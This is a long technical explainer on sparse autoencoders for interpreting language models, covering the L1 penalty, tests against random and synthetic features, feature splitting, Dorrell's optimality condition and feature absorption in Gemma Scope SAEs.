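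The pentagon from the toy model shows the effect of the L1 penalty. Suppose the activation vector points along the direction of feature 2 and has length 0.618. Feature 2 could be active at strength 0.618, or features 1 and 3, on either side of it, could both be active at full strength, since they add up to the same vector. An SAE whose latents matched the five features could reconstruct the vector perfectly either way. The penalty is 0.618λ for the one-feature explanation and 2λ for the two-feature one, so training favours the one-feature explanation. If features are rare, this explanation is nearly always correct. When features 1 and 3 are both active, it is wrong, and the mistake doesn't show up in the loss.

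The penalty also makes every recovered strength too low. If a single latent has exactly the right direction and the feature's strength is a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. Later designs avoid this bias by controlling the number of active latents more directly. The best known, TopK, keeps the k largest latents for each vector and sets the rest to zero.

Bricken and colleagues tried several dictionary learning algorithms more powerful than the sparse autoencoder (SAE). They chose the SAE partly because it could handle billions of vectors, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover information the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder does much the same calculation as an MLP layer, so the next layer could probably recover whatever the encoder can. Bricken and colleagues credit Lee Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on this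 approach earlier, and Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues developed it in parallel.

### Towards Monosemanticity

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 latents most closely.

One of these latents responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron matched it; the one with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages other than English, of which Arabic was a small part. The SAE had no access to what later parts of the network did with the activations, so the researchers also tested whether the network used the latent's direction. When they removed it from the activations, the model became worse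 at predicting Arabic characters. An SAE trained on a second transformer, which differed only in its random starting weights, had a very similar latent (the correlation between their activations was 0.91).

The researchers had picked that latent because it was easy to test. To find out how typical it was, one of them rated a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, because the strongest ones alone can be misleading. In total he rated 412 groups of examples, covering 162 latents and neurons. The score depended on how confident and specific his explanation was and how well it fitted the examples and the predicted tokens. The researchers considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, so he could not form any hypothesis about a typical neuron.

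Anthropic's language model Claude also did better with the latents than with neurons. It wrote an explanation of each latent or neuron, then judged which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

The ratings came from one person, who knew what the researchers hoped to find, and the model was very small. The difference between the medians is large enough that these limitations probably don't matter much for the comparison with neurons. The researchers were openly agnostic about the separate question of whether the latents were the network's own features. They wrote that they had found no satisfactory metric for whether an SAE was working, and that they relied on a mixture of inspection, reconstruction error, how often latents fired, and toy models in which they knew the answer.

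Researchers next scaled SAEs up to larger models. Bricken and colleagues had calculated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters for a layer of 10,000 neurons. By 2024, Anthropic had trained SAEs with millions of latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had done so on GPT-4. These were too many latents for researchers to read through, so they depended on language models to write and score explanations of them.

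### Random networks and random directions

An SAE is trained to keep both its reconstruction error and its number of active latents low. The training objective has no term for matching the network's features, because nobody knows what those features are. One way to test whether the usual scores make up for this is to apply them where there are no learned features to find.

Heap and colleagues tested SAEs on randomized versions of Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model explain the latents. To score each explanation, they showed the language model text with some tokens marked and asked whether the marks were where the explanation predicted. In many settings, latents from random networks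 scored about as well as latents from trained ones, especially in the larger models. Reconstruction quality was also similar. But the scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed the network fresh random numbers in place of each token's vector.

Bricken and colleagues had seen a clear difference in a test of this kind. When they shuffled their transformer's weights, many of the latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and most of the others made no sense. The two results can be reconciled, because a latent that fires only on the word "file" is easy to explain and so gets a high score. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each latent responded to, and found that latents became less tied to particular tokens in the later layers of trained networks, but not of random ones. Text is already sparse, because most words are rare, and a random network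 seems to preserve much of that structure. A high score therefore shows that a latent follows some pattern in the text, but the network may not have learned that pattern.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised the SAE instead. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They set each latent's direction at random, then allowed it to move only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or more. These restricted SAEs did almost as well as normal ones on the standard tests. Their explanations scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. In a test of using latents to edit a single fact, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

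Calling these directions "random" is slightly misleading, however. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restricted SAEs had plenty of room to learn. Freezing the directions completely reduced the share of variation explained from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. The frozen SAEs still matched normal ones at one task, finding a single latent that indicates a given concept, such as positive sentiment. With 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs, which seems fair.

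### Reconstruction without recovery

An SAE can have no reconstruction error and still have learned nothing about the features. For example, an SAE with 2m latents can copy any m-dimensional vector exactly by using one latent for positive values on each axis and another for negative values. About half of its latents will be active each time, so a sparsity requirement is needed to exclude it.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the problem is more general. They assumed that the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true and that features are rare enough to treat as occurring one at a time. The loss is then zero if and only if the SAE reconstructs each feature's direction correctly when that feature occurs alone. With more latents than features, many different SAEs can satisfy this. One may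 have a latent for each feature, while another may produce every feature's direction by summing several latents, none of which matches any feature. Both have essentially the same reconstruction error, so we cannot use it to tell them apart.

Their loss has no L1 penalty, and adding one would help in this idealised case. If several unit-length directions add up to another unit-length direction, their strengths must total more than 1 unless they all point the same way. When a feature occurs alone, reconstructing it with one well-aligned latent therefore always gives the lowest L1 penalty. This argument fails when features occur together, as in the pentagon example.

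Training might also fail to find the best solution even when the loss favours it. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features and two latents, where one latent fires for both features and the other never fires. Whichever feature is present, the SAE returns the average of the two directions. A better solution exists, but no small change to the weights lowers the loss, so training gets stuck. This helps to explain a trick used earlier by Bricken and colleagues, who took latents that had stopped firing and reset them to match vectors the SAE reconstructed badly. When Tang and colleagues did this for an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the SAE reached a lower loss.

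### Tests with known features

The direct way to measure recovery is to invent the features, mix them into vectors as superposition would, and count how many the SAE finds. Three groups have done this recently, with very different results.

| Test | Known features | Dimensions | Active at once, on average | SAE design | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, equally frequent features | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | TopK | 99.9% |
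| | | | | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none |
| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | TopK | 43% |
| | | | | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 7–9% |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | about 10 | TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka | 84–85% |
| | | | | ReLU, JumpReLU | 0% |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4 to 8 | ReLU with L1 penalty | 0–3.6% |

BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch of vectors rather than for each vector. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, and Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The tests also used somewhat different criteria. Tang et al. and Plascencia required a cosine similarity of 0.95, while Korznikov et al. note that only 3 of the 3,200 features reached even 0.8 with BatchTopK in the easier setting.

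The last row comes from *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026), which followed a protocol that the mathematician Lionel Levine had published as an open problem. The protocol was designed to determine when an SAE recovers every feature and when it merges features that tend to occur together. Each of 256 features had a random direction in 64 dimensions. Plascencia trained 20 SAEs in each of ten settings, which differed in the penalty, the number of latents and how many features occurred only alongside another. A feature counted as recovered if it had its own latent with a similarity of at least 0.95.

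None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the features, and none merged any by the protocol's definition. In the best setting, which had 512 latents, an average of about nine of the 256 features (3.6%) had a match. The average over all the runs was 0.42%. The similarity between a typical feature and its closest latent was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with about 0.35 for 256 random directions. Training for twice as long in one setting made almost no difference. Plascencia then trained another 3,300 SAEs, covering all 165 combinations in the protocol, with the more usual procedure of using a small random batch at each step. The best average was 4.6%.

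The reconstructions were almost perfect, but between 75 and 123 latents were active at a time, even though only four to eight features were active and the space had only 64 dimensions. An SAE that uses more directions at once than the space has dimensions can reproduce nearly anything, so its small error is little evidence that the directions are right.

This does not show that SAEs fail in general. Plascencia used the plain L1 design without resetting dead latents, used the same 256 random directions in every run, and notes that the features were denser than in many other toy experiments. But density is probably not the whole explanation, because TopK recovered nearly all the features in a space with 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active features. Korznikov and colleagues had strictly limited TopK to 20 active latents, matching that average. Nobody knows the average number of active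 features in a language model. Its features are also unlikely to be equally frequent, and when frequencies were unequal, even TopK found fewer than half of the features, nearly all of them among the most common.

There are good theoretical reasons to think that Plascencia's examples contained enough information to recover the features. Any 64 random directions in a 64-dimensional space are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, so two different combinations of up to 32 features each can never produce the same vector. Someone who knew the true dictionary could therefore, in principle, work out which features were active in almost every example. The classical theorems show that under strict conditions one can also recover the dictionary itself. The theorem by Spielman and colleagues covers dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions, which excludes superposition,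 but David Klindt and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse coding can in principle recover features in superposition too.

A solution can be guaranteed to exist and still be hard to find. Finding the sparsest explanation of a vector is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. An SAE's encoder makes only a single pass through one layer of weights. The TopK result shows that this is sometimes enough, but for a real network there is currently no way to tell whether an SAE's situation is like the top row of the table or the bottom one.

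### Use on practical tasks

Even when researchers cannot check the latents against the true features, they can test whether the latents are useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had once listed scaling SAEs and studying their basic science as its two main goals. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from the training examples. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which need much less compute. Because of this and similar work, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority "for the moment".

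*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion. SAEs at first looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods without SAEs then did about as well. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers report that SAEs repeatedly lost their advantage once they had found a strong enough method to compare them with. Kantamneni and Engels also mention successful uses of SAEs to remove bias from a classifier and to find unwanted features in a model of human preferences, but they note that each of these studies examined a single example and that the comparisons varied in rigour.

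These negative results mostly concern tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept and has labelled examples of it. A probe can use the labels, while an SAE must have learned the concept without them, so it isn't surprising that the probe usually performs better. The results are less informative about the situation Yun and colleagues had in mind, in which nobody knows what to look for.

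SAEs are still popular for that kind of exploration. Researchers use them to trace circuits and to steer models by turning latents up or down, and have applied them to networks that process X-rays or protein sequences. Related methods include transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. In all these uses, it is safest to treat a latent as a hypothesis about what the network represents. Bricken and colleagues did this with their Arabic latent by checking what else activated it and how removing it affected the model's predictions.

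## Feature splitting: why larger dictionaries give finer features

Researchers choose how many latents an SAE has, and the choice changes what the latents respond to. Bricken and colleagues saw this when they trained SAEs of different sizes on the same one-layer transformer. In the SAE with 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 latents, three responded to base64, and with 16,384, many more did. Bricken and colleagues called this *feature splitting*.

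Two of the three latents were easy to describe: one mostly fired on letters in base64 and the other on digits. The third was hard to describe until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It fired on base64 that encodes ASCII text, which nobody had expected a small language model to distinguish from other base64.

Latents for common words split in the same way. The smallest SAE had a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The larger SAEs had one for "the" in machine learning (favouring "dataset" and "classifier") and another for "the" in abstract algebra and topology (favouring "quotient" and "subgroup"). Latents from one size sometimes merged as well as split at the next size, so the splits didn't form a tree.

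### Why anyone would expect otherwise

Feature splitting is a puzzle only for someone who thinks that the network has a fixed set of features and that the SAE is finding them. If a dictionary is only a convenient summary of the data, a larger one should give finer features, just as sorting a library into 5,000 groups instead of 500 gives narrower groups.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) work out how an SAE should allocate its latents if each feature is a single direction, is either on or off, and doesn't overlap with the others. Whenever a feature occurs, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent and only the sparsity penalty λ if it has one. An SAE with N latents therefore does best by giving one to each of the N most common features. A larger SAE would keep all the smaller one's latents, including the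 base64 latent, and add latents for rarer features.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is still a fixed, idealised list of features, which dictionary learning would return if it had unlimited latents. On this view, many of these features lie close together because they have similar effects on the output, and a small SAE covers each cluster with one latent. The number of latents would then be like the resolution of a photograph, and getting it wrong would do little harm. But they also considered that the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed question.

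### Measuring a split

Most discussions of splitting concern *hierarchical features*. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) define two features as parent and child if the parent is active whenever the child is. For example, "dog" is the parent of "labrador" because every labrador is a dog. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting similarly, as when the inputs that activate one broad latent are approximately the union of the sets of inputs that activate several narrower ones, with almost no overlap between those sets.

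Chanin and colleagues counted splits using *k-sparse probing*, a method Gurnee and colleagues had developed for neurons. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use only k latents. To choose them, one trains a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty on its weights and keeps the k latents with the largest weights. One then trains an ordinary probe on those k latents. The probe is scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that the probe flags). Chanin and colleagues count a split if allowing one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03.

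They tested this on Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. The task was to recognise tokens that start with a given letter. For "L", the score jumped between k = 1 and k = 2, because one latent responded to lower-case "l" and another to upper-case "L". For "N", it barely changed. They chose the threshold by inspecting cases like "L", where the score jumped by between 0.05 and 0.1.

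If a latent makes no false alarms and fires on 85% of the right tokens, its F1 is 0.92, so a second latent that covers the rest adds 0.08. If the second latent covers less than about 6% of the right tokens, the gain is below the 0.03 threshold and the split isn't counted. Like other probes, this one would have missed the ASCII latent, because nobody was looking for it.

Chanin and colleagues don't think a split like the one for "L" is necessarily a problem. Both latents are easy to identify, and sometimes a researcher will want the distinction.

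### Does the network split its features, or does the method?

The network may hold features at several levels of detail, and a larger SAE has room for the finer ones. Alternatively, the network may have separate features for "the" and for physics, and the SAE creates a latent for "the" in physics because that takes one active latent instead of two.

Bricken and colleagues thought the first reading was probably right to some extent. If "the" and physics were separate features, their effects on the next token would add up, with one favouring words that follow "the" and the other favouring words common in physics. A network with a dedicated feature for the combination can make sharper predictions. That is a reason a network might learn such features, but the finer latents' predictions are weak evidence that it has them, because a latent whose direction was the sum of "the" and "machine learning"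 would also favour "dataset".

Chanin and colleagues found more direct evidence that the method contributes to splitting. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs they compared, those with fewer active latents at a time showed more splitting. The SAEs were all trained on the same model, so the model's own features can't explain why the sparser ones split more. *C²R* (2026) similarly attributes splitting to the usual penalties, which enforce sparsity on one activation vector at a time and do nothing to keep the latents consistent across vectors.

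### Why an optimal dictionary cannot keep a hierarchy

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, gives the most general argument for the second reading. Dorrell assumes nothing about what the network's features are and works out what any dictionary must look like if it is a local optimum, meaning that no small change to it lowers the loss. The loss is the SAE loss from the previous section, with the penalty written as 2λ instead of λ and the constant vector as b. Dorrell assumes the best possible non-negative activations for every vector instead of using an encoder.

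Suppose the dictionary has a parent latent for "dog", with direction w_P and activation z_P, and a child latent for "labrador", with w_C and z_C. Together they contribute z_P w_P + z_C w_C to the reconstruction. For any small number ε, this is equal to

(z_P − εz_C) w_P + z_C (w_C + εw_P).

One can therefore reduce the "dog" activation slightly whenever "labrador" is active, and tilt the labrador direction towards "dog", without changing the reconstruction. Reducing the "dog" activation lowers the total activation by εz_C. The tilted direction is slightly too long, and rescaling it to length 1 raises the labrador activation by about εz_C cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. The net reduction is about εz_C(1 − cos θ), which is positive unless the directions are identical.

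This trick fails if "labrador" is sometimes active without "dog", because "dog" would have to go below zero. One could avoid that by raising the dog activation by a constant everywhere and letting b cancel the effect, but the extra activation has a cost. Comparing that cost with the saving gives the condition for the pair to be stable:

(largest z_C while z_P = 0) ≥ (1 − cos θ) × (average z_C).

In a strict hierarchy the left side is zero, so the condition fails for any two different directions. In Dorrell's summary, an optimal feature "will never turn on only while another is active". The full condition covers all the latents together. It says that the list of cosines between one latent's direction and all the others, with the signs reversed, must lie in the convex hull of the other latents' rescaled activations on the vectors where that latent is off. (The convex hull of some points is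 the smallest region that contains them and has no dents.)

Independent sparse features pass easily, since each takes its full range of values while the others are off. Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" also pass easily if their directions are at right angles. If at least half the time no category is present, the categories are stable whatever their directions.

Splitting helps because the latents are mutually exclusive when each breed has its own and there is none for dogs in general, so the dictionary can be stable. Feature absorption, in which a general latent does not activate on cases that a more specific one covers, is a variant of this solution. The "dog" latent remains, but it activates only for dogs that have no latent of their own. Dorrell concludes that splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies, because dictionary learning would produce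 split latents whether or not the network had a hierarchy.

A similar condition limits which features the dictionary can leave in the reconstruction error. A missing feature can stay there if it varies widely while each latent is off. But if "labrador" has no latent and occurs only when "dog" is active, the dog latent's direction must include part of the labrador direction, even if the network stores the two at right angles. A researcher who used the dog latent's direction as the network's direction for "dog" would be slightly wrong, in a way that depends on which breeds have their own latents.

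### Where splitting ends

The stability condition doesn't predict how far splitting will go, so Dorrell considers a dictionary with as many latents as it can use. Suppose a vector activates two latents at right angles with strengths 3 and 4, for a total activation of 7. A single latent pointing in the vector's direction would reconstruct it just as well with an activation of only 5. So if latents are plentiful, the best solution never has more than one active at a time.

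Two vectors can share a latent only if they lie on the same ray, a half-line starting at b, because a latent can vary in strength but not in direction. Vectors closer to b than λ need no latent, because the penalty would raise the loss more than the better reconstruction would lower it. The best possible dictionary therefore needs one latent for each ray that contains any of the other vectors. When λ is small, b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. If a locally optimal dictionary has no reconstruction error longer than λ, adding another latent cannot lower the loss.

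Splitting ends early for very simple data. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents became active, one for each arm. A language model's activation vectors are unlikely to be arranged so simply. If nearly every vector has its own direction from b, splitting ends only when there is about one latent per vector.

This is a serious problem for the conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return the network's true features, because with the L1 penalty it would return something closer to a list of the training data. One therefore cannot find the right features just by making the SAE larger until its latents stop changing. The result doesn't mean that the latents of a moderately sized SAE are arbitrary, since real SAEs have far fewer latents than training vectors.

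### Testing the condition on trained SAEs

Dorrell also tested the condition on a real SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On web text like its training data, none of 14 million pairs of latents violated the condition. Including rarer latents raised the number of pairs to 77 million, still without a violation.

The same SAE did worse on unfamiliar data. When applied to other layers, it had no violating pairs at layers 7 and 9, 3 at layer 10, 22 at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. English Wikipedia caused none, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. For example, one latent responded to foreign words in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia, it fired so widely that a latent for grammatical words like "as" was active only when the foreign-word latent was too. In English text, the two were hardly ever active together. The hierarchy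 came from using the SAE on the wrong data, so the test is an easy way to notice that a dictionary doesn't fit its data.

Passing is weaker evidence than failing because the pairwise condition is easy to satisfy. A latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens needs to activate only once without its parent, even at a hundredth of its usual strength, so a nearly perfect hierarchy could pass. Dorrell also tested larger groups of latents, but not exhaustively, and the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum.

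The theory also covers only the L1 penalty, not designs such as TopK, and it assumes a perfect encoder. The encoder matters for another kind of splitting, which can occur without a hierarchy.

### Continuous features

Some features seem to take a continuous range of values. In several language models, the activation vectors for the days of the week or the months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. A circle has infinitely many directions, so on Dorrell's account an SAE could keep dividing it into finer features indefinitely.

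Michaud and colleagues saw feature splitting begin in SAEs trained on points from a circle. Four latents, two per axis, are enough to reproduce every point. But SAEs with 8 or 24 latents reached a lower loss by *tiling* the circle, with each latent firing on its own short arc. Adding latents continued to lower the loss up to dozens of latents for the circle, and up to at least ten thousand for spheres in more dimensions.

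The worry is that these latents are then unavailable for other features. Michaud and colleagues model how an SAE allocates latents among features. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and a feature's loss falls as n^−β when it is given n latents. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its size N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), because dividing a common feature more finely reduces the loss more than finding a rare one. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features.

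A single continuous feature can cause this. In one simulation, the most common feature was continuous and the others were either on or off. When β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents to represent the continuous one.

Nobody knows whether real SAEs are in this situation. If each latent in Gemma Scope matches one feature, the latents' firing rates suggest an α between 0.5 and 0.7. The spheres with six to eight dimensions had a β of about 0.05. With those values, tiling would be a serious problem. However, all the points on these spheres had the same length. When Michaud and colleagues let the length vary, as it would if a feature could be strong or weak, the SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension. They consider this the strongest argument that tiling isn't a serious problem in practice.

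The encoder probably explains this apparent conflict with Dorrell's theory, which arises because changing a vector's length doesn't change its ray. An SAE latent fires when the vector's component in one direction exceeds a threshold. If all vectors have the same length, a high threshold picks out a narrow arc of the circle, but if lengths vary, the same threshold also picks out long vectors outside the arc and misses short ones in the middle of it. The tiled solution would still have a lower loss, but an ordinary encoder can't implement it.

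Evidence from a real model falls in between. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five designs of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B to see how they represented continuous concepts such as years, colours and temperatures. None of the designs represented each concept with a small fixed group of latents. In most designs, some of the latents for years followed the last digit, firing every ten years, and others indicated the decade. The latents overlapped and were partly redundant, and reconstructing a concept took many more latents than the concept had dimensions. The designs included TopK, which has no L1 penalty, so that penalty can't be the only cause.

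*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that some splitting is unavoidable if too few latents can be active at once. If a feature fills d dimensions and the SAE can use only k < d latents at once, the number of latents needed grows at least in proportion to (1/ε)^((d−k)/k), where ε is the largest error allowed. For a circle and one active latent, halving the error means doubling the number of latents.

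Their remedy is to replace single latents with groups, each of which can represent several dimensions and counts as one unit for sparsity. On GPT-2, they picked the units that best detected a family of concepts, such as weekdays, and tested whether these also revealed which member was present. A single group did so 86% of the time, compared with 69% for the best ordinary SAE, which could use up to six latents. However, the reconstructions preserved slightly less of the model's performance, and the groups were somewhat harder for a language model to explain. In Mistral-7B, where a month name was expected, removing the group for months from the activations cut the probability of one from 86% to 41%, so the model uses that subspace.

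Other researchers have built the hierarchy into the SAE itself. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, designed an SAE that represents a general concept such as "dog" together with particular breeds. It is hard to tell whether the network itself has such a hierarchy or the new design imposes it, as the old design imposed splits. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found no agreed requirements for a meaningful hierarchy of features. They proposed some and applied them to SAEs trained on visual data. The latents provided a basis for sensible hierarchies, but current methods still had trouble establishing good ones.

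## Feature absorption: why a latent fails to fire where it should

Chanin and colleagues discovered absorption while testing how well SAE latents work as classifiers. They used the first-letter task because every input has an indisputable answer. A language model receives each token as a code number, without its letters, so it has to learn spelling from its training text. Gemma 2 2B has learned first letters well enough that, after a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", it can usually complete "dog has the first letter:" correctly.

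The researchers recorded the activation vector at the word and trained a linear probe for each letter. They looked for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. For most letters, one or two latents stood out, but none of the Gemma Scope SAEs did as well as the probes. The letter latents had high precision but low recall in SAEs with few active latents, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

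Most earlier studies had not looked at recall. To measure precision, one only has to read the text on which a latent fires, but to measure recall one also needs to know where it should have fired.

### The latent that missed "short"

In a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. On a prompt containing several S words, it fired on all of them except "short", although the probe classified "short" as an S word and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", fired there instead.

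The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it added roughly as much of the S direction as latent 6510 would have.

To find out whether the model used this, the researchers set the latents to zero one at a time. They added back the reconstruction error so that flaws in the SAE wouldn't affect the result. They measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

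The ablation might have had an effect only because the model needs to know which word it is spelling. To test this, the researchers removed the part of latent 1085's direction that lay along the S probe and repeated the ablation with what was left. This had no significant effect, so the model was getting the first letter from the S component of latent 1085.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours absorption

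Let p be the network's direction for "starts with S" and c its direction for "short". Suppose they are perpendicular and have length 1, and that the activation vector for "short" is p + c. An SAE with a separate latent for each direction reconstructs this vector exactly, with both latents active at strength 1. The L1 penalty is then 2λ.

The SAE can also point the "short" latent along p + c. Rescaled to length 1, this direction is (p + c)/√2, so the latent has to fire at √2, or about 1.414. The reconstruction is still exact even though the S latent doesn't fire, and the penalty is only 1.414λ. Nothing changes for the other S words.

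If p is active on 25% of inputs and c on 5%, always together with p, the average penalty for separate latents is (0.25 + 0.05)λ = 0.30λ. With absorption it is (0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.414)λ, or about 0.27λ. (The proof by Chanin and colleagues gives 0.25λ because it lets the merged direction have length 1.414, but the conclusion is the same.)

Training can reach this solution gradually. If the "short" latent takes over a fraction δ of the S direction, the two activations add up to

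(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²),

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.414 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, prove this for features of any strength. They also show that TopK SAEs have a similar incentive. Absorption replaces two active latents with one, which leaves a place free for something else.

The S latent can fail to fire on "short" and still have the right decoder direction, because an SAE has separate encoder and decoder weights. An encoder direction of p − c gives 1 for p and 0 for p + c. The decoder direction is still exactly p, so someone who inspected only the decoder would not see the failure.

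A forum post, *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, had already argued that the L1 penalty would make latents represent common combinations of features. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four invented features, which had perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was active 25% of the time and the others 5%. When all four were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. The researchers then changed one thing, so that feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 took on both directions. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly. (Plascencia's SAEs merged no features, but they hardly recovered any either.)

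Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the strength of feature 0 vary slightly, feature 0's latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 with both features at full strength, and didn't fire at all with feature 0 at 0.75. A single merged latent can't adjust the two strengths separately, so feature 0's latent fires weakly as a correction. In another variant, feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases, and feature 0's latent still dropped to 0.67 when both were present. Dorrell's condition would allow two separate latents here, so this weaker absorption may result from how the SAE was trained.

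Researchers also use "absorption" for something close to the opposite. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that specific features such as "apple" and "pear" collapse into a shared direction for fruit. The SAE then loses the specific features, whereas latent 6510 lost part of the general one. Suppose k of these features are active at once, and each adds its own part, of length α, to the shared direction. If the penalty is λ per active latent, separate latents incur a penalty of kλ. One shared latent incurs only λ but leaves a squared error of kα², so its total loss is lower when λ > α²k/(k − 1). In all 30 settings tested, this formula predicted the switch to a shared latent to within 15%.

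### Measuring the absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues measure how often cases like "short" occur. For each letter, they first find the main latents with a k-sparse probe, so that an ordinary split, such as upper-case and lower-case "L", doesn't count as absorption. They then collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires. For each of these words, they estimate the effect of ablating each latent. They count the word as absorbed if the largest effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and the latent responsible has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the linear probe classifies correctly.

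They chose these thresholds by inspecting examples, but report that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would work about as well. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses words for which two or more latents share the S direction and words on which the main latent still fires weakly. It also doesn't work in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model will give its answer, so changing the activations at the original word has little effect.

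Dalili and Mahdavi measure absorption without ablations. Their test requires one latent to supply at least 40% of the activation vector's component along the probe direction while the main latents don't fire. It takes less compute and works in every layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the component.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including several hundred from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption rates were higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at a time. The effect of size makes sense, because an SAE needs a latent for "short" before that latent can absorb the S direction. Choosing a better sparsity setting doesn't solve the problem. The best setting differed from letter to letter, and rare letters such as Z did best with very few active latents.

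### What "should have fired" means

If latent 6510 is described as "starts with S, except 'short'", then it should not fire on "short". Its failure to fire there is an error only if the network has a feature for words starting with S that is active on "short" regardless of what an SAE's latents do. The superposition hypothesis provides this assumption. Without it, if neuron 4e:55 had failed to fire on a cat face, researchers would only have narrowed their description of the neuron.

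No one can observe the network's feature directly, however, so the test uses a supervised probe, which limits the test to labelled properties. The probe's direction might also differ from the one the network uses, though the second ablation on "short" is good evidence that the two directions at least overlap.

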